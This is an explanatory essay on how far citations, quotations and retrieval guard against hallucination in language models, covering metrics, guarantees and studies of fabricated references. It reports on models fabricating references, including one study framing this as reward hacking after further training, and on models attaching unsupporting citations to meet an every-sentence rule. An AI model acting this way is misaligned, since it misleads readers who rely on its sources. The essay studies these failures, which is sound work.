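# How reliable citations and attribution are as a safeguard against hallucination in language models

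## Language models, retrieved sources and citations

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, search assistants and tools that summarise documents run on such models. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain false or baseless statements, which readers usually can't identify from the wording. This fault is commonly called hallucination. A popular remedy is to have the system cite sources, so that readers can check each statement against a document. How much this protects readers depends on how the citation was produced, which depends on how the model writes.

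### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Before computing the probabilities, the program divides the scores by a setting called temperature, which controls how random the draw is. When the temperature is near zero, the program almost always picks the top-scoring token.

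The scores come from training. Developers adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large collection of documents. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A high probability means that a sentence is typical of the language, not that it is correct.

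### Why fluent text can lack any basis

Even if someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training documents, a model can learn how birthday sentences are written from those about other people. After "her birthday is", the likely continuation will then be some date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

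"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and proves that training a model to match the distribution of text leads to errors even when the training documents contain none. The proof relates writing to an easier task, in which the model's own probabilities are used to sort an even mixture of valid statements and plausible false ones. A model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods, at a rate of roughly twice its sorting error or more. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has no way to sort the ones that its training did not cover. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training documents appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The result applies to any program that training has fitted closely to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

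This bound applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain on how the field grades its models. Most of the popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A program could avoid hallucination by looking up a fixed list of questions in a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would have limited use.

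Unless something in the system prevents it, a language model generates the author, title and year of a reference the same way it generates any other text, such as a person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a well-formed title and a year, but none got either right.

### What retrieval adds

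Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a language model with facts it may lack. A search step finds documents relevant to the question and places them in the model's input, and the model then writes its answer as a continuation of both. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words and represented the content of each as a vector, a list of numbers. For each question, the system computed another vector and gave the generating model the passages whose vectors matched it best. The collection of passages is separate from the model's parameters, so an operator can replace it when facts change without retraining the model. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the term now covers any system that inserts retrieved documents or search results into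 the prompt, usually out of the user's sight.

Retrieval reduces errors. Lewis and colleagues had people compare quiz questions written by their retrieval system with questions from a similar generator that worked without retrieval. The judges found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of 452 pairs and the other generator more factual in 7.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives hallucination rates for gpt-5-thinking, a later and much stronger model, on three tests of factual writing. The rates were 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% without web browsing, and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it. Most of the reduction came on the third test, where the model had done worst without browsing.

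But a model given a document can still draw on what it learned in training. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They also noticed that after the system wrote the first token of a book title, the rest no longer seemed to depend on any particular passage. The generator could finish the title from memory. This is harmless when the memory is right, but it also allows the model to make statements with no basis.

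In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2026) tested 33 models on synthetic documents, such as leases, which he generated from a database so that he knew every correct answer. Models that were very good at finding facts in the documents could still invent facts that the documents did not contain. Three models showed the same weakness when summarizing clinical trials in *Faithful by Design* (2026). Evaluators graded the summaries on six dimensions, and the summaries scored worst for including claims with no basis in the trial record.

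### Claims, sources, citations and quotations

Retrieval does not produce citations by itself, so a standard retrieval-augmented system needs an extra mechanism to point back to the documents, as *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) notes. This survey of 134 papers also found somewhat inconsistent terminology. The stated goal was to "cite" evidence in 75% of the papers, to "attribute" in 62% and to "quote" in 13%, and many papers used more than one of these terms.

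A claim is one checkable statement in a model's answer. A source is a document or passage that a reader can trace a claim to. A citation is a marker, such as a bracketed number, that links the claim to the source. An exact quotation is text that appears word for word in the cited source.

Suppose a trial report contains this sentence: "In a 12-week trial of 412 adults with mild asthma, attacks fell by 18% on the drug." A user asks a system about the drug, and it answers, "The drug cuts asthma attacks by 18%." The system adds a marker that links to the report and prints the report's sentence underneath, word for word. The answer is the claim, the report is the source, the marker is the citation, and the printed sentence is an exact quotation.

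Claims often need more than one source. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, give the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, and a reader needs both to check the date. An answer can therefore be correct even if its citations are incomplete. They found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered correctly, its citations included all of the needed evidence if one document stated the answer explicitly, but 87% of it if the answer depended on a chain of two to four documents.

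### Before, with or after the claim

A system can select evidence before writing a claim, generate the citation with the claim, or search for a citation afterward.

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a system in which the model first copies relevant excerpts from the source documents and groups them, one group for each planned sentence. It then writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group and the sentences before it, and the excerpts serve as the citations. In the asthma case, the model would pick out the trial sentence and then write a claim from it.

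Slobodkin and colleagues compared a system that selects evidence before writing with one that writes the answer and citations together. On questions that call for long answers, an automatic checker judged about 79% of the evidence-first system's sentences supported by their citations, against 50% for the other system. On summaries of several documents, the evidence-first system scored lower, at 80% against 89%. Its citations were much shorter, however, with about 93 tokens of cited text per sentence in the summaries, compared with 844 for the other system. Slobodkin and colleagues report that the shorter citations cut the effort of checking facts by more than half.

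Writing the citation with the claim is simpler and faster, because one pass of the model does everything. Even within one pass, the order matters. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model called GopherCite to write a claim, a document title and a verbatim quotation as a single string, in that order. Since the model writes from left to right, the probability of the string splits in two:

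$$P(\text{answer, evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

where $q$ is the question and $c$ the retrieved documents. The model has settled the claim before it writes the first word of the quotation, and it then produces a quotation to go with that claim. The documents were in the input all along and may well have shaped the claim, but nothing in the method ensures it. Menick and colleagues say openly that they make no attempt to guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model made the claim.

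In after-the-fact citation, the system drafts the answer and only then searches for matching text. The claim "The drug cuts asthma attacks by 18%" might come directly from the model's parameters, perhaps learned from a press release in the training documents. The search would then find the trial report because its wording matches the claim.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations while generating an answer with adding them afterwards, mostly using one small model with 8 billion parameters. On one collection of questions, the best method for adding citations afterwards supplied 75% of the reference citations, while the best method for adding them during generation supplied 37%. Retrieval made the largest difference under either approach. On a set of factual claims, it raised the score for correct citations from 27% to 77% in the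 system that cited during generation. The scores would surely be higher with a current model, and I would put more weight on the retrieval finding than on the ranking of the two approaches.

A finished answer looks the same to the reader whether the model drew on the source when it produced the claim (citation faithfulness) or the system found the source later. Either way, the reader sees a sentence, a citation marker and perhaps a quotation.

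### A real source, an exact quotation and a claim that is too broad

The asthma answer would pass many checks, because the trial report exists, the quotation matches it exactly, and the figure of 18% is right. But the trial followed adults with mild asthma for 12 weeks, while the claim also covers children, people with severe asthma and patients who take the drug for years. A reader could not confirm all of that from the quoted sentence alone, so the quotation does not fully support the claim. Because the system printed the whole sentence, a careful reader can notice that the trial was narrower than the claim. If it had printed only "attacks fell by 18% on the drug", the quotation would still have been exact, but the reader could not have seen this difference.

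Language models often overgeneralize when they summarize research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that left out the limits on who had taken part, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarize these abstracts, the number of summaries containing one ranged from 19 for Claude 2 to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B.

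One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people over 26 weeks. In Llama's summary, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while a temperature of zero rather than 0.7 cut the odds by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee classified wording without checking whether the broader conclusions were justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates will have changed since then. Missing or invented sources cannot explain these broader conclusions, since every model was given the right text.

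Menick and colleagues note in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true." The asthma trial, for example, could have been badly run, or five larger trials could have found no effect. A claim worded as carefully as the report would then be supported but wrong.

A cited answer can go wrong because the source does not exist, the quotation is inexact, the quotation does not support the claim, the model never used the source, or the claim is false. A program can compare a quotation with the source text and block it if the two do not match. It has no equally simple way to check whether a finding about "412 adults with mild asthma" supports a claim about everyone who has asthma. Anyone building or judging such a system needs to know which of these faults the design can rule out and which can only be measured.

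## Stating exactly what is guaranteed

A vendor who says a system "never hallucinates citations" may mean only that every citation leads to a real document. To judge this statement, a reader needs to know which property of the answer it concerns, how firm the promise is, and whether the vendor is counting claims or whole answers.

### Five separate properties

Each row of the table below describes a variation on the asthma trial in which one property holds and the next fails. In the last row, the property that fails is the first one.

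| What holds | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The trial report is real, but the answer quotes it as saying that attacks fell by 28%. | The quotation is exact |
| The quotation is exact | The answer quotes "attacks fell by 18% on the drug" correctly, as evidence that the drug has no side effects. | The source supports the claim |
| The source supports the claim | The answer gives the report's finding with all its limits, but the model wrote it from memory and attached the report afterward. | The model used the source |
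| The model used the source | The model took the figure of 18% from the report, but the report contains a misprint and the real figure was 8%. | The claim is true |
| The claim is true | Attacks really did fall by 18%, but the answer cites a report that nobody ever wrote. | The source exists |

A guarantee that a cited source exists needs to define what counts as existing. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, describes one that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation", an official-looking title that the researchers' checks matched to no valid law. Some software uses a narrower test and treats a source as real if it is on the list of documents the operator supplied. Whether a source exists can also depend on when it is checked. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) point out in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* that a system can cite exactly the right passage of a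 document that someone has since overwritten.

Invented sources can be a small part of the citation problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations that 15 models made to numbered legal provisions. Of the cited provisions, 1.6% did not exist, and 45.2% existed but did not support the claim. Even a perfect filter for invented sources would have missed nearly all of the bad citations.

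The gap between quoting a source exactly and supporting a claim is just as wide. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer clinical questions with quotations from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The check for verbatim quotation also allowed small differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. "In a 12-week trial ... attacks fell by 18% on the drug" would therefore count as verbatim, although the ellipsis omits that the participants were adults with mild asthma.

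*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 230 financial questions, includes a false claim that had a source and a true claim that had none. One agent wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. This figure appeared in reading notes it had retrieved on an investment book, but the book itself gives an average of about 2.5%. Another agent correctly defined the cost of capital, although nothing it had retrieved contained the definition.

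### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) introduces a definition of support that much later work builds on, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a source supports a claim if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [claim]", at whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen.

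The broad claim that the drug cuts asthma attacks by 18% fails the test set by Rashkin and colleagues, who told their raters to reject any text that leaves out important context or changes even slight details.

The test works only on a claim that a reader can understand on its own. "He was 25 years old" could be about anyone, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" still lacks a time. If the conversation was about his first solo album, the full claim is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. Rashkin and colleagues call such a paraphrase, with the context filled in, an explicature. The reader may also need the date of the answer, for instance to interpret a claim that Harrison died "over 15 years ago".

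A source can support a claim without stating it. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues' paper, the source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, and the reader has to work out his age at the time. In a harder example, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy. Because people differ in what they know and what they will infer, Rashkin and colleagues had five people rate each example and took the majority view.

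The raters first read the text without the source and said whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the text. This order matters because people who have the source in front of them tend to fill in missing context from it and forgive vague sentences.

AIS does not check whether the source is correct, so a false claim passes if the source contains the same error. It is also a yes-or-no test, while many bad citations fall somewhere in between. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses a five-level scale to separate faults such as a dropped qualifier or a reversed finding. Zhang and colleagues distinguish full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. For Claude Opus 5, 97.7% of claims had a verbatim quotation and at least partial support, while 37.1% had full support. Anyone who reports the share of claims that sources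 "support" should therefore specify whether it includes partial support.

### Scoring the citations in an answer

To score a whole answer, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced a benchmark called ALCE. It uses an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text implies another. Write $\phi(\text{text}, s) = 1$ if the checker finds that the text implies sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. Let $C_i$ be the set of passages that sentence $s_i$ cites. The citation recall of the sentence is

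$$R(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the checker reads all the cited passages joined together. The recall of the answer is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision is meant to catch citations that add nothing. ALCE calls a citation $c$ irrelevant if it does not support the sentence by itself and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

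$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average score of all its citations.

Suppose a system has three documents about the asthma drug. Document A is the trial report, B states that Arlen Pharma makes the drug, and C states that Arlen Pharma has its head office in Denmark. The system writes four sentences:

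| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a 12-week trial, attacks fell by 18% in adults with mild asthma who took the drug. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The drug's maker has its head office in Denmark. | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| The drug works equally well in children. | A | 0 | A: 0 |
| The drug costs 40 dollars a month. | none | 0 | no citations |

Document A is enough to support the opening sentence, so B is irrelevant to it. The sentence about Denmark needs both B and C, so both citations score 1. Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Coverage, the share of claims with at least one citation, is 75%, even though one of the three cited sentences has no support.

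ALCE's precision rule can give no credit for partial support. Suppose the opening sentence cited a press release instead of B, and the press release said only that attacks fell by 18% on the drug. The citation would support part of the sentence but still count as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues' human judges gave credit for partial support as long as the citations together fully supported the sentence. Under that rule, the answer's precision would be 80%. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 39.5% precision under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under a revised one.

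Both measures also reflect the mistakes of the checker, which agreed with human judges on about 85% of recall decisions and 78% of precision decisions. Gao and colleagues write that high recall "entails a well-supported and truthful answer", but that holds only if the cited passages are true. A high score also doesn't make an answer useful. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect recall and precision, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness separately.

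### Correct and faithful citations

Neither AIS nor ALCE tests whether the model used the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim. They call it faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the claim.

Their example is a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have generated it from what it learned in training and then picked a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to try to tell these cases apart.

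Under this definition, only a correct citation can be faithful. But a model can draw on a document that does not support what it writes, and knowing this can help an evaluator find the cause of an error. It is therefore better to record separately whether the document supports the statement and whether the model used the document.

Other researchers use similar terms for different things. In *ProvenAI* (2026), "citation fidelity" measures whether the titles of the cited documents match those of the expected ones. An answer could score perfectly even if none of its claims were supported. *ProvenAI* separately tests whether the model used a document by removing it and checking whether the answer or its citations change.

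### Three kinds of guarantee

Some guarantees hold for every output. According to citeformer's *Guarantees*, this tool for generating text with citations gives zero probability to any citation marker that does not match a supplied source, provided the model runs on the user's own machine. In one test, the model was told to cite sources 7 and 8 when there were only six. It did so every time without the restriction and could not with it. The guarantee still depends on the code being correct and on the supplied list containing real documents.

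The same page lists support as "verified", but this is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, because an entailment checker assesses the finished text and can be wrong. The page also states that the tool does not check whether the source is correct.

A weaker guarantee holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses a conformal method, which sets a cut-off from labelled examples, to limit the share of unsupported citations that go unflagged. Such guarantees generally assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones.

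Such a limit applies to the share of unsupported citations that go unflagged, so the share of unflagged citations that are unsupported can still vary widely. If the limit is 10% and 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, about 10 of them go unflagged. Even if the system flags no good citations by mistake, about 1% of the 910 unflagged citations are then unsupported. If 600 of the 1,000 are unsupported, about 60 go unflagged, and they make up 13% of the unflagged citations. The guarantee holds in both cases, but a reader who trusts unflagged citations is much worse off in the second.

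A measured error rate describes how a system performed in a test and does not guarantee that its next output will be correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five errors. In one, the answer gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Weighted for how the sample was drawn, the estimated error rate was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that interval corresponds to between 95 and 963 errors. It is wide because 100 claims is a small sample for estimating the rate of a rare error.

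A program can guarantee for every output that each cited source is on a given list and that each quotation matches the source's text. A system's developers can usually offer only a probabilistic guarantee or a measured rate for whether a source supports a claim. It takes an experiment to find out whether the model used the source, and evidence from outside the system to find out whether the claim is true.

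A hospital might be told this about a system: "On 500 questions that nurses asked in October, two pharmacists judged that the cited passages fully supported 97% of claims." This is a good statement of a measured rate because it specifies the property, the judges and the questions. But the rate is per claim, and a nurse reading one answer will want to know whether every claim in that answer is supported.

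### From claims to answers

If each claim has support with probability $p$, and errors are independent, an answer with $n$ claims is fully supported with probability $p^n$. For 20 claims at 97%, this is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

So nearly half of the answers contain at least one claim without full support. The table shows how quickly the share of fully supported answers falls with length:

| Claims supported | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
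|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

For 95% of 20-claim answers to be fully supported, about 99.74% of claims would need support.

Real systems show the same gap. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. On data protection law, a system that combined GPT-5 with keyword search had an unsupported-claim rate of 1.5%, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim because the answers averaged 17.9 claims each.

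Counting hallucinations per response instead of per claim can even reverse a ranking. *AgenticFinBench* ran the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in several harnesses, which are the programs that supply a model with tools and instructions. It counted a claim as hallucinated if nothing the agent had retrieved or calculated supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. In a harness called Pi, 0.62% of claims were hallucinated, compared with 0.92% in one called WorkBuddy. But Pi's responses were three times as long, averaging 127 claims, and 41.7% of Pi's responses contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 27.4% of WorkBuddy's.

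### When errors cluster

Errors are rarely independent. If a search finds nothing useful, or the question rests on a false assumption, much of the answer may be wrong. An early mistake can also lead to later ones. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work in which hallucination rates often rose toward the end of an answer.

Take 100 answers with 20 claims each, in which 60 of the 2,000 claims lack support. If the errors are spread as thinly as possible, they spoil 60 answers and leave 40% fully supported. If they are packed into as few answers as possible, they spoil only three and leave 97%. The rate per claim is 97% in both cases. For answers of equal length, without any assumption of independence,

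$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - n(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; \text{share of answers fully supported} \;\le\; p$$

The 54% figure lies between these limits, and clustering of errors makes the true share higher. In the test by Das and colleagues, the GPT-5 system made 51 unsupported claims about data protection law. If these had been scattered at random over its 149 answers, about 43 answers would have contained at least one, but only 30 did. The effect was larger for GPT-6 Astra, which had the lowest hallucination rate in *AgenticFinBench*. About 1.4% of its claims were neither supported by its records nor confirmed by outside sources. If these errors had been independent, about 36% of its responses would have contained at least one, but only 13.5% did. Differences in answer length probably explain part of both gaps.

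Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and that nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred independently at that rate, even responses with only two statements would contain at least one about half the time.

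When errors cluster, more answers are free of them, but the faulty answers contain more on average. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses from three document assistants. Gemini's faulty responses contained an average of four each and ChatGPT's 1.5, though the sample is too small to rank the products. Someone who finds one unsupported claim in an answer has good reason to check the rest more carefully.

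It also makes a test less informative than its number of claims suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the total number of claims, $n$ the number per answer and $\rho$ the correlation between errors in the same answer. With 2,000 claims, 20 per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the test is worth about 417 independent claims. The margin of error around a 3% rate grows from about 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. *AgenticFinBench* allows for this by resampling whole questions, rather than single claims, when it computes its intervals.

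Das and colleagues also report how many answers contained one unsupported claim, how many contained two, and so on. Of the 30 faulty answers from the GPT-5 system, 15 had a single unsupported claim and one had five. These counts show a buyer whether a system's unsupported claims are spread across many answers or concentrated in a few, which neither the rate per claim nor the rate per answer shows by itself.

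## Asking or training a model to cite

The simplest way to get citations is to ask for them in the prompt. Developers can also train a model to cite. With either method, the model can still write any token at any point, so the method can change how often citations are good but can't guarantee that any particular one is.

### Citing from memory

A model without documents has to generate references from what it learned in training, as it does with people's birthdays. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten commercial models the same topics with and without a request for references. The models wrote no formal citations in the 3,030 answers without the request, but wrote 69,557 when asked. Depending on the model, 11.4% to 56.8% of these citations had no close match in three scholarly databases.

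The later stages of training seem to make models more likely to fabricate when asked for citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared three base models, which had completed only the first stage of training, with further-trained versions of the same models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained versions but reduced it in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

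Extra instructions can make fabrication worse. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 questions from six groups of academic fields, using five versions of the prompt. The basic version asked for a paragraph with five references. Three others each added one requirement: references from a given range of years, a survey of the field with eight references, or no claim of access to training documents. The fifth version combined all three. A program looked up the 17,443 references in two databases and labeled each one found, fabricated or unresolved, depending on how closely it matched a record. The table gives the percentages found and fabricated, in that order.

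| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.1 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 9.0 / 44.2 | 6.8 / 36.9 |
| Range of years | 11.9 / 34.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 1.4 / 45.5 | 1.1 / 39.4 |
| Survey | 47.5 / 16.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 2.0 / 54.7 | 3.8 / 43.6 |
| No claim of access | 34.9 / 16.5 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 7.8 / 41.0 | 4.5 / 39.8 |
| All three | 10.6 / 35.9 | 0.5 / 45.2 | 0.1 / 50.7 | 0.8 / 38.6 |

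Requiring references from a given range of years more than doubled Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate. Yet at most 2.7% of references fell outside the range, so nearly all of them would have passed a check of years and formatting. The ranges all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years, a period with little coverage in these models' training data. The ten models Naser tested also had a fabrication rate 19 percentage points higher overall when asked for recent references than for foundational ones.

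Added demands did not always do harm. Claude Sonnet found more real references for surveys than for single paragraphs, perhaps because a survey has room for well-known works. The fabrication rates in the table are probably too low. When Zhao and colleagues checked 35 unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated and only four were real.

These models are fairly old, but newer ones still invent references. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected 375,440 references from 13 models and found that 14% to 95% were invalid, depending on the model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses. When any of the 26 models named a real paper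 with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented.

Such references do get published. The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI in June 2026 after several organizations disputed its claims about them, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The detection company GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations and found that only 5 led to real, accurate sources, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026).

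A separate lookup can catch many invented references, at the risk of rejecting real ones. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this step on 6,475 genuine references and 2,967 fake ones. The fakes include real papers listed with a wrong author or venue, so the counts don't measure how often models invent papers. On references taken from actual manuscripts, GPT-5.2 flagged 78% of the fakes but also 48% of the genuine references. Yuan and colleagues' own system, which searches the web and scholarly databases, flagged 95% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine references. Because genuine references far outnumbered the fakes, about a quarter of that system's flags were false alarms.

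### When every sentence must have a citation

Operators often add a rule that every sentence must have a citation. If a claim has no valid source, a model can obey this rule only by leaving the claim out or giving it a bad citation, and the rule does not favor leaving it out.

The last sentence of the four-sentence answer about the asthma drug gave a price of 40 dollars a month without a citation, and none of the three documents mentions a price. Under the rule, the model might cite the page about the manufacturer for that sentence. Coverage would then rise from 75% to 100%, while citation recall would stay at 50% and precision would fall from 60% to 50%. The answer would look better documented, but a reader would lose the one visible sign that the price had no source.

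If the model were allowed to abstain, it could leave out the price or write that the documents do not give one. Leaving it out would raise recall to 67%. But the ALCE benchmark gives any uncited sentence a recall of zero, so a statement that the documents give no price would score no better than the invented price. Developers who use such a score to choose prompts or train models should exempt statements that the documents lack the requested information.

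Abstention also changes how to read an error rate. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Among the references it did give, the rate was

$$\frac{10.2}{100 - 52.1} \approx 21.3\%$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 would give a user fewer invented references in total, but each reference it gave would be more likely to be invented. Some of the refusals were surely right, because 50 of the 69 missing references had been fabrications in published papers. A real paper might still have fitted those passages, so refusing was not always the best response.

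Permission to abstain may have little effect by itself. Naboulsi added a line to the prompt allowing open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters to abstain, and they almost never did. Naboulsi contrasts this with an experiment on science problems in which stronger models, given more elaborate instructions, went from never abstaining to abstaining 27.3% of the time.

### Citing from supplied documents

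When a system has documents to work from, the designer also has to decide when the system selects its evidence. The system built by Slobodkin and colleagues selects it before writing. A program searches the documents for each excerpt the model produces and discards any it cannot find, so the remaining excerpts are real quotations. Each planned sentence starts from a group of these excerpts, so every sentence has a citation. On questions calling for long answers, the comparison system, which cited while writing, left 26.9% of its sentences uncited, which may explain much of its lower score for support.

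Selecting evidence first does not ensure that the sentence comes from that evidence. During the writing step, the model sees the documents with the chosen excerpts marked, so it can still draw on the surrounding text or its memory. Combining planning and writing into a single step raised the share of supported sentences from 79% to 89% for long answers but lowered it from 80% to 73% for summaries.

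Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with citing afterward on four datasets. They report that citing afterward gave higher coverage (the share of reference citations that the system supplied) but lower correctness (a measure that combines precision with recall).

| Dataset | Coverage: while writing | Coverage: afterward | Correctness: while writing | Correctness: afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
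| FEVER (factual claims) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |
| ALCE (questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |

Only FEVER clearly shows the trade-off. On ALCE, citing afterward did better on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness barely differed. The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated definitions. Correctness is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a value of 94% requires recall of at least 89%. Recall and coverage have nearly the same definition, yet coverage was 27%. This result is too weak a basis for a designer to choose between the two approaches.

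Buchmann and Gurevych combined the citations a model wrote with measures of how closely each document matched the answer's wording and how much weight the model's attention mechanism gave the document. This improved the citations by at least 5% in relative terms, averaged over their datasets, without retraining the model.

### Training on examples

In supervised training, developers collect questions, documents and well-cited answers, and adjust the model until it gives those answers high probability. The model learns where citations usually go and which document each one usually points to. The quality of the examples, which language models often write, limits what it can learn.

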